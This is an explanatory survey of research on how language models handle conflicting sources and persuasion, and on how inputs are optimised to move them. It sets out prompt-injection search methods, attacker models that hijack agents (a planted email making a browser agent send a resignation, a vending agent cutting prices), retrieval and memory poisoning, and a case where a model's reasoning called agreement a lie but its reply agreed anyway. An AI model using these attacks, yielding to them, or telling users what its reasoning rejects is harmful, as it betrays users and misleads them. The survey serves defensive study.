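A search often returns pages that contradict each other. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) took questions with a single factual answer and collected up to ten Google results for each. For about 25% of the questions, the results supported different answers. When the researchers asked people how they chose an answer, the most common reason was that more pages supported it. People also considered how trustworthy the sites were and whether an answer fitted what they already knew.

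*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) paired contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages arguing for yes or for no. It analysed which features of a page affected the model's answer, partly by editing the pages. Relevance to the question had a large effect, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, had little. This is a weakness because relevance is not evidence of truth, and anyone writing a page can easily make it match a question that users are likely to ask.

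Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of a source's name. They took fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities from NeoQA, an existing dataset, so that models would have no knowledge of them from training. For each of 7,440 conflicts, they showed the model two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and asked which value was right. Then they attributed each table to an invented source and asked again. They measured the preference for a source as

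$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

where $A$ is the answer in the table attributed to that source. If naming a government registry raises the probability of its answer from 50% to 70%, the preference is 20 percentage points. The researchers ran every conflict with the tables in both orders, to separate the effect of the source from that of position.

The 13 open-weight models tested, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, ranked sources in mostly the same order. Government sources came first and newspapers second, followed by named individuals and social media accounts. All the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

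Schuster and colleagues' result is consistent with Wan and colleagues' finding that models neglect signs of quality. Schuster and colleagues stated the source outright and used tables with the same layout, so the model had little else to judge by. On a real page, the source's name is only one of many things in the text that could affect the model's answer. The name is also easy to fake, since anyone can put "civil registry" at the top of a page, just as a seller can display a laboratory's mark.

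A model's stated trust in sources is a poor predictor of what it will do. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated ratings with their choices in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of sources. In 139 of them, the ratings favored the same source as the choices but significantly more strongly, and in 38 they favored the other source.

The order of documents can matter as much as their source. Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B one passage supporting its own answer and one contradicting it. The model favoured the passage that came last: its memorisation ratio was 33% when the supporting passage came first and 83% when the contradicting one did. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, and order had almost no effect on GPT-4.

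Dates should help when facts change, but the evidence that models use them well is limited and old. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites research from 2021 in which models did much worse than people on questions whose answers depend on the date. People don't always use dates either, and in Liu and colleagues' study they gave recency as a reason less often than majority support, the source or common sense.

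### How much should five reports count?

Repetition needs a standard of comparison, because several reports can be good evidence or almost none. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a lamp lasts ten years. The odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If each independent report supporting the claim has a likelihood ratio of 3, then after $n$ of them

$$\text{odds} = 0.25 \times 3^n, \qquad P = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}}$$

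One report raises the probability to 0.43 (odds of 0.75), and five independent reports raise it to 0.98 (odds of 60.75).

Now suppose that one reporter wrote the first report, $r_1$, and four websites copied it. The likelihood ratio for all five texts is a product of two parts, where $H$ means that the claim is true:

$$\frac{P(r_1 \mid H)}{P(r_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(r_2, \ldots, r_5 \mid r_1, H)}{P(r_2, \ldots, r_5 \mid r_1, \neg H)} = 3 \times 1$$

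The right-hand part is 1 because the websites would have copied the report whether or not it was true, so the probability should stay at 0.43 however many copies the reader finds. A reader who mistook the copies for independent reports would go from doubting the claim to being nearly certain of it.

Copies add evidence that a report is true if the websites check before publishing. Suppose each site reprints 90% of true reports and 60% of false ones, and that the sites check independently. Each reprint then multiplies the odds that the report is true by 1.5, and the four together raise the probability from 0.43 to about 0.79. A reader has to know how text came to be repeated to weigh it properly, and often can't tell that from the text.

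### Do models discount copies?

Schuster and colleagues set a government source, the kind their models ranked highest, against social media accounts. In one version, two accounts each supplied the same table. In another, one account supplied the table twice. In a third, two accounts shared one table, with both names in its header. The researchers measured how far each version shifted the answer compared with one table from one account.

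| Evidence against the government source | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, table shown twice | 33.9 |
| One account, table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, table shown once | 6.2 |

Showing the table twice was enough to make every model favour the social media account over the government. The shift came mainly from the repeated text and hardly at all from the number of people who vouched for it. This is nearly the reverse of how the models should respond, because a second copy adds evidence only if it comes from a different account.

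The researchers then told the models to assess the sources and not to let repetition affect the answer. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with and without repetition worked better. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this fine-tuning reduced the repetition effect by up to 79.2%.

These models had to choose an answer without writing out any reasoning, and real pages rarely contain identical tables. Metales and colleagues used short news reports instead. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge of them. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share they accepted after reading different sets of reports.

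| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical, from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three worded differently, from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten identical, from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

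After three copies of a report, the two smaller models accepted far more claims, as they should after independent confirmation. A note explaining that all three reports were reprints of a single wire story made no significant difference. Llama 3.2 responded only when the copies came from different outlets. Both smaller models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three, so they weren't simply counting reports. The prompt's length doesn't explain the drop for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports.

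The larger models had other faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could barely raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to discounting copies, since the rise in its acceptance rate from 64% to 76% wasn't statistically significant. But it accepted all the claims when the three reports used different words. Reports with different wording aren't necessarily independent, since anyone can ask a language model to rephrase an article.

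Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Three reports that share one source should count as one report, and the model accepted 64% of claims after seeing one report. With the note, it accepted none, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. When the researchers attached a similar note to the three differently worded reports, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning against the claim. Someone who wanted to discredit a true story could add such a note to a page that a deployed model reads.

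Copying is common in ordinary news. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, Metales and colleagues' software matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the genuine copies they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication, and involved no attempt to deceive. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that would have matched, and because the software compared wording and so missed rewritten copies. When the researchers tested it on 200 articles that phi4 had rewritten, it didn't link any of them to the originals.

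A product could remove copies before the model reads them. In a simulation where one false report came with ten verbatim copies, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from every group of matching texts. The models then accepted false claims 10 to 24 percentage points less often, but the method had no effect when the copies were reworded. A second method, which compared names, numbers and quotations, caught most rewrites by language models, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source.

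### When the document should win

A model's knowledge can become outdated after training ends. Liu and Roth give the example of Amazon Web Services, where Matt Garman became chief executive in June 2024. A model trained on older text may name Andy Jassy, and it should change that answer if a reliable document names Garman. Documents are also more reliable than the model's memory for obscure facts. In Xie and colleagues' test, GPT-4 got 48.7% of the PopQA questions wrong without documents.

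How often a model should defer to a document depends on both the model's accuracy and the document's. Suppose a document is right 95% of the time, regardless of whether the model is right, and consider only the cases where exactly one of them is right. If the model answers this kind of question correctly half the time, the document is right in 95% of those cases. If the model is also right 95% of the time, the document is right in only half of them. If the model is right 99% of the time, the figure falls to 16%. A model should therefore defer readily to a document about who produced an obscure film, but very rarely to one about what the capital of France is.

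The models in Zhao and colleagues' study were much worse than this at telling good documents from bad ones. On PopQA, correct documents led the models to fix 81% of their wrong answers, but false documents led them to change 87% of their right answers to wrong ones. Models that changed their answers less readily would have kept more of the right answers, but also more of the wrong ones.

Metales and colleagues measured how often models reject true information by including true updates to well-known facts among their claims. After three identical reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the true updates and 16% of the falsehoods. When the three reports used different wording, it accepted 41% of the true updates and 31% of the falsehoods. Its resistance to claims that contradicted its training led it to reject most of the falsehoods, but also more than half of the true updates.

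## Can an adviser or another model argue a model out of a correct answer?

Unlike a web page, a seller's agent can respond to a model's objections. If the buyer's agent objects that another lamp lasts longer, the seller's agent can dispute the figures, claim expertise or repeat itself until the buyer's agent concedes. In experiments on this kind of exchange, persistent pressure has led even recent models to abandon correct answers.

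### The standard test

The experimenter asks a question and continues only if the model answers correctly. A persuader, usually another model or a set of messages a model wrote in advance, then argues for a particular wrong answer over several turns. After each turn, the experimenter asks the question again and records the answer. Some experimenters also record the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gives to the token for its answer.

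Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Earth is Flat because…*, tested this on five models using easy factual questions, such as who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale. The persuader asserted a wrong answer (Noah instead of Jonah), then had up to three more turns to argue for it. By the end, it had misled GPT-4 on 20.7% of the questions the model had answered correctly, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama-2-7B on 78.2%.

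The researchers asked each follow-up question off the record, so that neither the question nor the answer stayed in the conversation. This let them check whether a model that said it agreed had also changed its answer. In roughly a quarter to a half of its conversations, ChatGPT at some point agreed with the false statement but still gave the right answer off the record.

Each conversation ended as soon as the model gave a wrong answer, so the misled rate could not fall from one turn to the next. Some of the rise may have happened by chance, since every extra check gives a model whose answers vary another opportunity to answer wrongly. Neutral conversations with the same number of checks would show how much.

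Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, repeated the test on six older or smaller models. They scored robustness as 100 minus the percentage of answers that persuasion turned from right to wrong. Larger models did not always score higher. Qwen 2.5-7B averaged 49.3, while the version ten times larger averaged 32.5. The models were least robust on medical questions, averaging 18.0, compared with 43.5 on general knowledge. Asking the models to state their confidence, which the researchers had considered as a possible defence, made them yield sooner.

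*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) tested how well one model could persuade another when each answered the other's objections, which let the persuader adapt. The model being persuaded rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5 after each argument. Persuaders usually made their largest gains with their first two arguments. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama-3.3-70B, but more flexible on matters of opinion.

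### Longer pressure on recent models

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the exchange to 25 turns. A model played a user who was sure of a false belief, never conceded, and wrote a new one-sentence challenge in response to each reply. Another model judged whether the target model had "collapsed", meaning it had asserted the false belief as a general truth in its own voice. Partial concessions didn't count. The table shows how often four commercial models collapsed on 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype.

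| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model did not state the correct position at the start. Leaving those questions out hardly changes the four rates at turn 25, which become 64%, 73%, 91% and 97%. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. A person who labelled 100 turns without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 88% of them.

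These rates are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 20.7% in 2023, because the newer test lasted much longer, used an adaptive opponent and counted what the model said in the conversation without also questioning it outside that conversation. Pre-written challenges produced substantially fewer collapses than adaptive ones, so a short scripted test will probably understate what a determined opponent can do. The opponent also spoke as the user, whom models are trained to help. A seller's agent is not the user, and a model that distinguished between the two might resist the agent better.

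### Which appeals worked

Xu and colleagues used a single style of persuasion in each conversation: repetition, logic, the speaker's credentials or emotion. Logical appeals misled the model most often in 15 of the 20 combinations of a model and a question set, and appeals to credentials did so in the other five. The logical arguments could be made up, such as a claim from whale palaeontology that only Noah could have been swallowed.

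Emotional appeals did better in SPINE, where the model's position weakened in 44.3% of the turns that used them, a higher rate than for any other tactic. But the simulated user chose its tactics as the conversation went on. It may have turned to emotion when the model's position was already weakening, which would make emotional appeals look more effective than they are. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports a single case in which DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 accepted that the Earth is flat after the user turned the argument into a matter of personal trust.

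The same appeal can also have opposite effects on different models. When Huang and colleagues presented the persuader as a supervisor, Llama 3.3-70B's robustness on general knowledge fell from 45.3 to 31.6, while Mistral 7B's rose from 8.9 to 27.4.

### Do actions follow the stated answers?

An agent that gives a wrong answer may still act correctly. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* compared models' statements with their actions by asking for their position on a moral or safety question and also giving them a task in which their choice of tool implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant might suggest support for veganism. After ten rounds of information-based persuasion, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 72.7% of cases and its action in 43.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 27.2% and 37.8%, so its actions changed more often than its answers.

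Stated positions changed early in the conversation and then levelled off, while actions kept changing. A developer who checked only what the model said could miss much of the later change in its actions. But most of these questions had no agreed right answer, so a change was not necessarily a mistake. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B changed their chosen action in almost half of a set of morally ambiguous scenarios, but persuasion was largely ineffective in less ambiguous ones.

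For factual questions, Bozdag and colleagues had models choose from several answers after the conversation. In 64% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, the model both said it supported the false claim and chose the false answer. These percentages presumably cover only conversations that ended in stated support, since GPT-4o mini scored 78% even though it usually resisted.

A model's stated support for a claim was sometimes misleading because the claim had changed during the conversation. One model reported complete support for the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, but its message only endorsed using the claim as a humorous exaggeration, followed by the facts, to teach people about seeds.

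### Wrongly yielding and wrongly resisting

A model could get a perfect score on all these tests of false claims by never changing its mind. It would then also reject every true correction. Measuring both faults takes two error rates:

$$Y = P(\text{wrong after} \mid \text{right before, persuader wrong})$$

$$R = P(\text{wrong after} \mid \text{wrong before, persuader right})$$

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, measured the rates at which models wrongly yield to persuasion ($Y$) and wrongly resist it ($R$) on exam questions from 13 subject areas. The persuader argued for a plausible wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if the model's first answer was wrong. The table shows both error rates after three turns.

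| Model | Wrongly yielding ($Y$) | Wrongly resisting ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 1.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every answer it was offered, so its low rate of wrongly resisting does not show good judgement. GPT-4o accepted true corrections more often than false ones (85% versus 51%). Some of that gap may come from differences between the questions, because a model is probably less confident in the answers it gets wrong and so changes them more readily.

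Which error matters more depends on the adviser. Suppose that when the model and an adviser disagree, exactly one of them is right, and that the adviser is right with probability $c$. The chance that the model ends up wrong is

$$E = (1-c)\,Y + c\,R$$

With GPT-4o's error rates and an adviser who is right in 90% of disagreements, $E$ is 18%, while a model that always gave in would be wrong only 10% of the time. With an adviser who is right in 10% of disagreements, $E$ is 47%, while a model that never gave in would be wrong 10% of the time. Yielding to bad advice about half the time, however reliable the adviser is, therefore serves the user poorly in both cases. The model needs to yield more to good advisers than to bad ones.

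In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models trained only to resist false claims largely lost the ability to accept true corrections, and models trained only to accept true corrections became worse at resisting false claims.

### Good arguments, deference and lost evidence

A model may give up a correct answer because it is responding to an argument that seems good, because it is deferring to whoever is speaking (which researchers call sycophancy), or because it has lost track of its original evidence in a long context. An operator would need a different remedy for each cause: improving how the model judges arguments, making it less likely to agree by default, or reminding it of the evidence.

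One way to test for updating is to vary only the argument. Repeating a claim without an argument adds no evidence, so a model that responded only to arguments would ignore the repetition. On one of Xu and colleagues' question sets, three further repetitions doubled the rate at which GPT-4 was misled, though the initial rate was low. Arguments generally had more effect than repetition, which suggests that their content also had some effect.

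The study of GPT-5 and other models also tested the effect of content when models read texts instead of having a conversation. The researchers gave models long political texts and masked the sentences most relevant to the question. Even with 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed its stated position in 90% of cases after reading conservative works. The change apparently didn't depend on the specific arguments about that question, although a book's general outlook can itself be a kind of evidence.

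Researchers can test for deference by keeping the argument the same and changing the model's relation to the speaker. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that all the models it tested became more resistant when the prompt made them third-person observers of the exchange. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) uses finer conditions, in which a user pushes the same wrong answer as a plain statement, a personal belief, a firm conviction, an expert's view or the view of most people. According to *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026), Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) found that models accept claims more readily from sources that call themselves experts, even when the claims are wrong. Giving more weight to experts isn't always deference, because real expertise is evidence that a claim is true.

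The written reasoning of some models gives more direct evidence. When Tang and colleagues analysed collapses in these models, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases. In one conversation, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly said that the sensors detect metal, and maintained this until turn 12. In its reasoning at that turn, it described agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but its reply agreed with the user and omitted the note. Written reasoning may not include everything that affects a reply, so when the correct position is missing from the reasoning, the model may have changed its answer or may only have left that position out.

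A model that scores low on a developer's sycophancy test may still abandon a correct answer when an adviser argues against it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's audit averages of 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.60 for Opus 5.5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The audit measures unprompted praise, agreement and contrition, whereas an insistent adviser prompts the model to agree.

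The least likely explanation for most of these results is that the model no longer had access to the evidence. Many models gave in within the first turn or two, when the context was still short, and the four commercial models in SPINE received the full conversation each time. The facts at issue also came mostly from training, so the models didn't depend on the context for them. An agent is more likely to lose evidence if its only source is a laboratory report it read many pages earlier. To check for this, an experimenter could replace the persuader's messages with neutral text of the same length, or show the report again just before the final question.

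### One wrong member in a group

Products increasingly have several agents discuss a task before one of them acts. A group can correct one member's mistake, but a confident member who is wrong can also persuade the others. Suppose four agents start with the right answer and a fifth argues with each of them separately for a wrong one. If each yields with probability $Y$, independently of the rest, the wrong answer wins a majority when at least two give in:

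$$P(\text{wrong majority}) = 1 - (1-Y)^4 - 4Y(1-Y)^3$$

With GPT-4o's $Y$ of 51%, the probability that the majority fails is about 70%, which is higher than for a single agent. If $Y$ were 20%, it would be 18%. These figures are simplified calculations, not measurements of real groups. Agents built on the same model may yield to the same arguments, in which case their votes aren't independent and adding more agents offers less protection. An agent that yields may also start arguing for the wrong answer.

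The outcome of a real discussion also depends on who speaks first. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, when Llama 3.1 70B was paired with the weaker 8B version, the pair's accuracy varied with which model spoke first. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies larger networks, where one agent tries to change the others' beliefs and the researchers repeatedly measure whether its influence spreads or fades.

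If one agent persuades two others, their agreement adds little evidence that the answer is correct. An agent that joins later may see all three agree and take that as strong support. To judge how much their agreement counts, it would need to know what each had concluded before the discussion began.

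## How are inputs designed and optimised to move a model?

The author of a web page can't answer a model's objections as an adviser can, but can try many versions of the page on a model beforehand and publish the one that works best. This kind of design is a search. The designer fixes a target output $y$, such as a decision to buy a particular lamp, and looks for text $s$ that makes it likely in a context $c$:

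$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \; P(y \mid c, s)$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the texts the designer is able and willing to use. A seller may control only one product description with a length limit, and may refuse to write anything false. A thief's only constraint may be that a moderator must not notice the text. Designers rarely know the exact context because users word their requests differently. In practice, they maximise the average over contexts that seem likely. The objective has the same form whether the best text is an instruction, a piece of evidence or gibberish.

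### Four ways to search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most methods as the same loop. They generate candidate texts, score them by the model's response, keep the best, and use those to guide the next candidates. The methods differ in where the candidates come from and how much of the model the designer can see.

Gradient-guided search requires the model's weights, which let the designer calculate how a tiny change in a token's numerical representation would alter the probability of the target output. But text is made of whole tokens, so the method has to replace each ideal change with a real token, which often has a different effect from the one calculated. GCG, a well-known version, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a 20-token string. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable for language models and generally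 prefer methods that work directly on text.

Sampling and selection requires only the ability to query the model. The designer generates many variants of an input, tests them, keeps the most successful and varies those again. Nasr and colleagues had a language model write the new variants. A third option is to train a language model as an attacker, making it more likely to write texts like those that succeeded. Training takes a lot of compute, but the attacker can then write text for a new task without starting another search. People can also write the inputs themselves, reading each response and guessing why an attempt failed.

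Nasr and colleagues used all four methods against published defences. Two of these defences are meant to stop injections. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The other defence in the table, RPO, adds an optimised prompt to block jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output.

| Method | What the designer needs | Result |
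|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search | The model's weights | 96% success against RPO |
| Sampling and selection | Permission to query the model | Over 95% success against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching |
| Trained attacker | Many queries, and computing power for training | 98% success against RPO |
| People | Access to the system, and time | 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching |

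A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The attacks in the table were adaptive, meaning the attackers revised them in light of the defence. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. The results therefore show what an extensive search can find, and a typical attacker may do worse.

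One text the search found against Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step that had to be done before the user's request. It resembles the lamp seller's false report about an employer's purchasing policy. Repeating the user's request does little against such a text, because a model that believes the text will treat the attacker's task as part of the user's.

### Models trained to attack

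OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to find prompt injections that hijack the agent built into its Atlas browser. The training used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Before committing to an attack, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. Outside attackers have less information because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

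This attacker steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's example, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI did not give a success rate in its announcement.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a later attacker, also called GPT-Red, which trained against a group of defending models that were learning to resist it at the same time, so it had to keep finding new attacks. In scenarios that differed from its training, it found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and didn't state in its announcement how many attempts each side made. GPT-Red also refined attacks on a simulated copy of an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. When it used them on the real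 agent, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

Researchers outside the large companies have trained attackers too. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), a trained attacker did better than hand-written templates against Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Against stronger models, however, training can fail before it starts. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, explain why. Their attacker writes a group of $K$ injections for each task and learns by comparing the ones that worked with the ones that didn't. If each works with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both kinds is

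$$1 - (1-p)^K - p^K$$

With groups of eight, this chance is 57% when $p$ is 0.1 but only 0.8% when $p$ is 0.001. If no injection ever works, the attacker has nothing to learn from. For this reason, two existing training methods both finished with a 0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra.

Yin and colleagues instead trained a small attacker model, with 4 billion parameters, on a series of increasingly robust targets. The choice of targets mattered a lot because the attacker had to be able to beat each new one occasionally. After training on GPT-5 nano and then Luna, it succeeded against Luna within ten attempts in 87.5% of test cases, compared with 1.4% for an attacker that started with the older GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 nano. After a final stage of training on Terra, its success rate against Terra was 45.0%, compared with 1.6% for an attacker that had skipped Luna.

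Single attempts on Terra succeeded 18.3% of the time. If every attempt had that chance, independently of the others, ten attempts would succeed in about 87% of cases:

$$1 - (1 - 0.183)^{10} \approx 0.87$$

The measured 45.0% is much lower than independent attempts would produce, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain cases. All ten attempts failed in more than half of the cases, so repetition helps a designer less than the single-attempt rate suggests.

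According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the same family, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues' results, since the models, tasks and kinds of injection all differ. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the low failure rate may be a poor guide to how the model would do against other attackers.

### Planted documents must also be found

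The methods above assume that the model will read the text. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step first picks the few documents that best match a question, and the model answers from those. Leaving aside cases where the model would have given the target answer anyway, a planted document succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{target answer} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

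Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, designed an attack around these two factors. The search step they studied turned the question and every document into lists of numbers and fetched the documents whose numbers were closest to the question's. A good argument for a false answer might not match the question closely enough to be fetched, while a text that only repeated the question would match it perfectly but support no answer. They therefore wrote each planted text in two parts, one to match the question and one to support the false answer.

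The attackers planted five texts per question, each supporting a false answer they had chosen, in a collection of about 2.7 million. On one set of questions, the model gave the false answer 97% of the time, although the attackers had no access to the existing documents, the search tool or the model. The size of the collection offered little protection because only the few documents closest to the question reach the model. Five planted texts can take up most of those places, and models usually abandon a remembered answer when every document they see contradicts it. However, the attackers knew the questions in advance, and the attack would be harder if they had to guess what users would ask.

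*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a single planted text, which must compete with genuine documents. The text describes the correct answer as outdated, which gives the model a reason to discount the genuine documents too. The first version worked on the chosen question but failed on other questions that drew on the same knowledge. To make the attack work on those too, the researchers had a language model write up the false claim as a coherent piece of knowledge.

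### Memory poisoning

Text can influence later sessions through an agent's memory only if the agent saves it, retrieves it during a later task and then acts on it. Chu reports a high success rate for the MINJA attack, but that rate measures only how often the agent saves the text. Chu also cites experiments in which injected memories redirected later tasks.

The delay makes the designer's search harder, since the text has to work in a context that doesn't exist yet. It may also make the text harder for the agent to judge. Suppose a seller's page leads a purchasing agent to note that its user prefers a certain brand of lamp. When the user next asks for a lamp, the page is no longer in the context. Unless the agent recorded where the preference came from, the note looks like something the user said. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build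 up across sessions, so there is no common measure of how often they succeed from start to finish.

### Rewriting pages for answer engines

Publishers also search for text that moves models, for ordinary commercial reasons. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means rewriting a page so that services that answer questions from web pages, such as Perplexity, cite it more often or more prominently. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and asked for an answer with citations. Then they had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways and compared the answers. Their main measure was each page's share of the words in the answer, with more weight for words near the beginning.

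| Change to the page | Weighted share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| More fluent writing | 24.7% |
| Added references | 24.6% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Added keywords from the question | 17.7% |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41% and the main source of the often-repeated claim that GEO increases visibility by "up to 40%". On Perplexity, adding quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%. But Martinez (2026) points out in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* that the researchers uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them.

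*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), a larger test of similar rewrites in six subject areas, found much weaker effects. It measured how much earlier a model cited the rewritten page. With GPT-4o mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area produced a significant gain, all in product recommendation. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. The best rewrite moved a retail product up 0.36 places on average, while putting its original description first in the context moved it up 2.77.

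Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Aggarwal and colleagues to the papers' different measures, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without being cited earlier. In their results, gains also shrank as more competitors adopted the same method, and approached zero when all of them did, because one page can move up the list only if another moves down.

Neither experiment tested whether a search would still find the rewritten page. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a full search system with 171,003 web pages, where a keyword search picks candidates, a second model reranks them, and a third writes the answer. Rewriting only a page's main text often made the page less visible. Martinez puts the average losses at about 9% for appearing in the top 20 search results, 16% for the top 10 after reranking, and 6% for being cited. Also optimising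 titles, headings and other structural fields reduced these losses. The researchers chose pages that had already reached the answering model, so a rewrite had more room to lower a page's ranking than to raise it. The losses might be smaller for pages that started lower in the ranking.

A rewrite can therefore make a document more likely to be cited once retrieved but less likely to be cited overall. For example, if it raises the chance of citation after retrieval from 30% to 36% but lowers the chance of retrieval from 50% to 40%, the overall chance of citation falls from 15% to 14.4%.

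Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found good evidence that rewriting a page can change how a model uses it once retrieved. None of the studies showed a lasting effect across several services on whether pages are found or on what users do next. Raw traffic figures can overstate the effect of optimisation. On one website that had optimised some of its pages, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular.

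### Product text for shopping agents

Sellers can apply the same methods to product listings, where a higher place in a recommendation is a reasonable proxy for more sales. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 detailed shopping requests with Amazon listings and tested fifteen hand-written rewriting strategies. Martinez reports that ten of the strategies had no effect or a negative one, while instructions that the researchers optimised systematically worked better. General advice on how to write for models seems less useful than testing many versions and keeping the best.

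Sellers can also use outright injection. Martinez cites an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues (2025) in which manipulated text raised a model's recommendation rate for a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. CORE, a method from 2026, often moved a product to the top of the list across four model families. Its designers gave each model a fixed list of ten products, so they didn't test whether a search would find the altered one.

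### Where does presentation become manipulation?

Aggarwal and colleagues defend publishers who optimise their pages for answer engines. These engines can satisfy readers without sending them to the source sites, and publishers can't see how the engines choose sources. Publishers have always edited pages for their readers, and a model now often reads a page before any person does. Clear prices, dates and sources also help the model report the page accurately. Small sites may benefit most, because they struggle to earn the links from other sites that raise search rankings. When the researchers added references to all five source pages at once, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose by 115.1% and the top page's fell by 30.3%.

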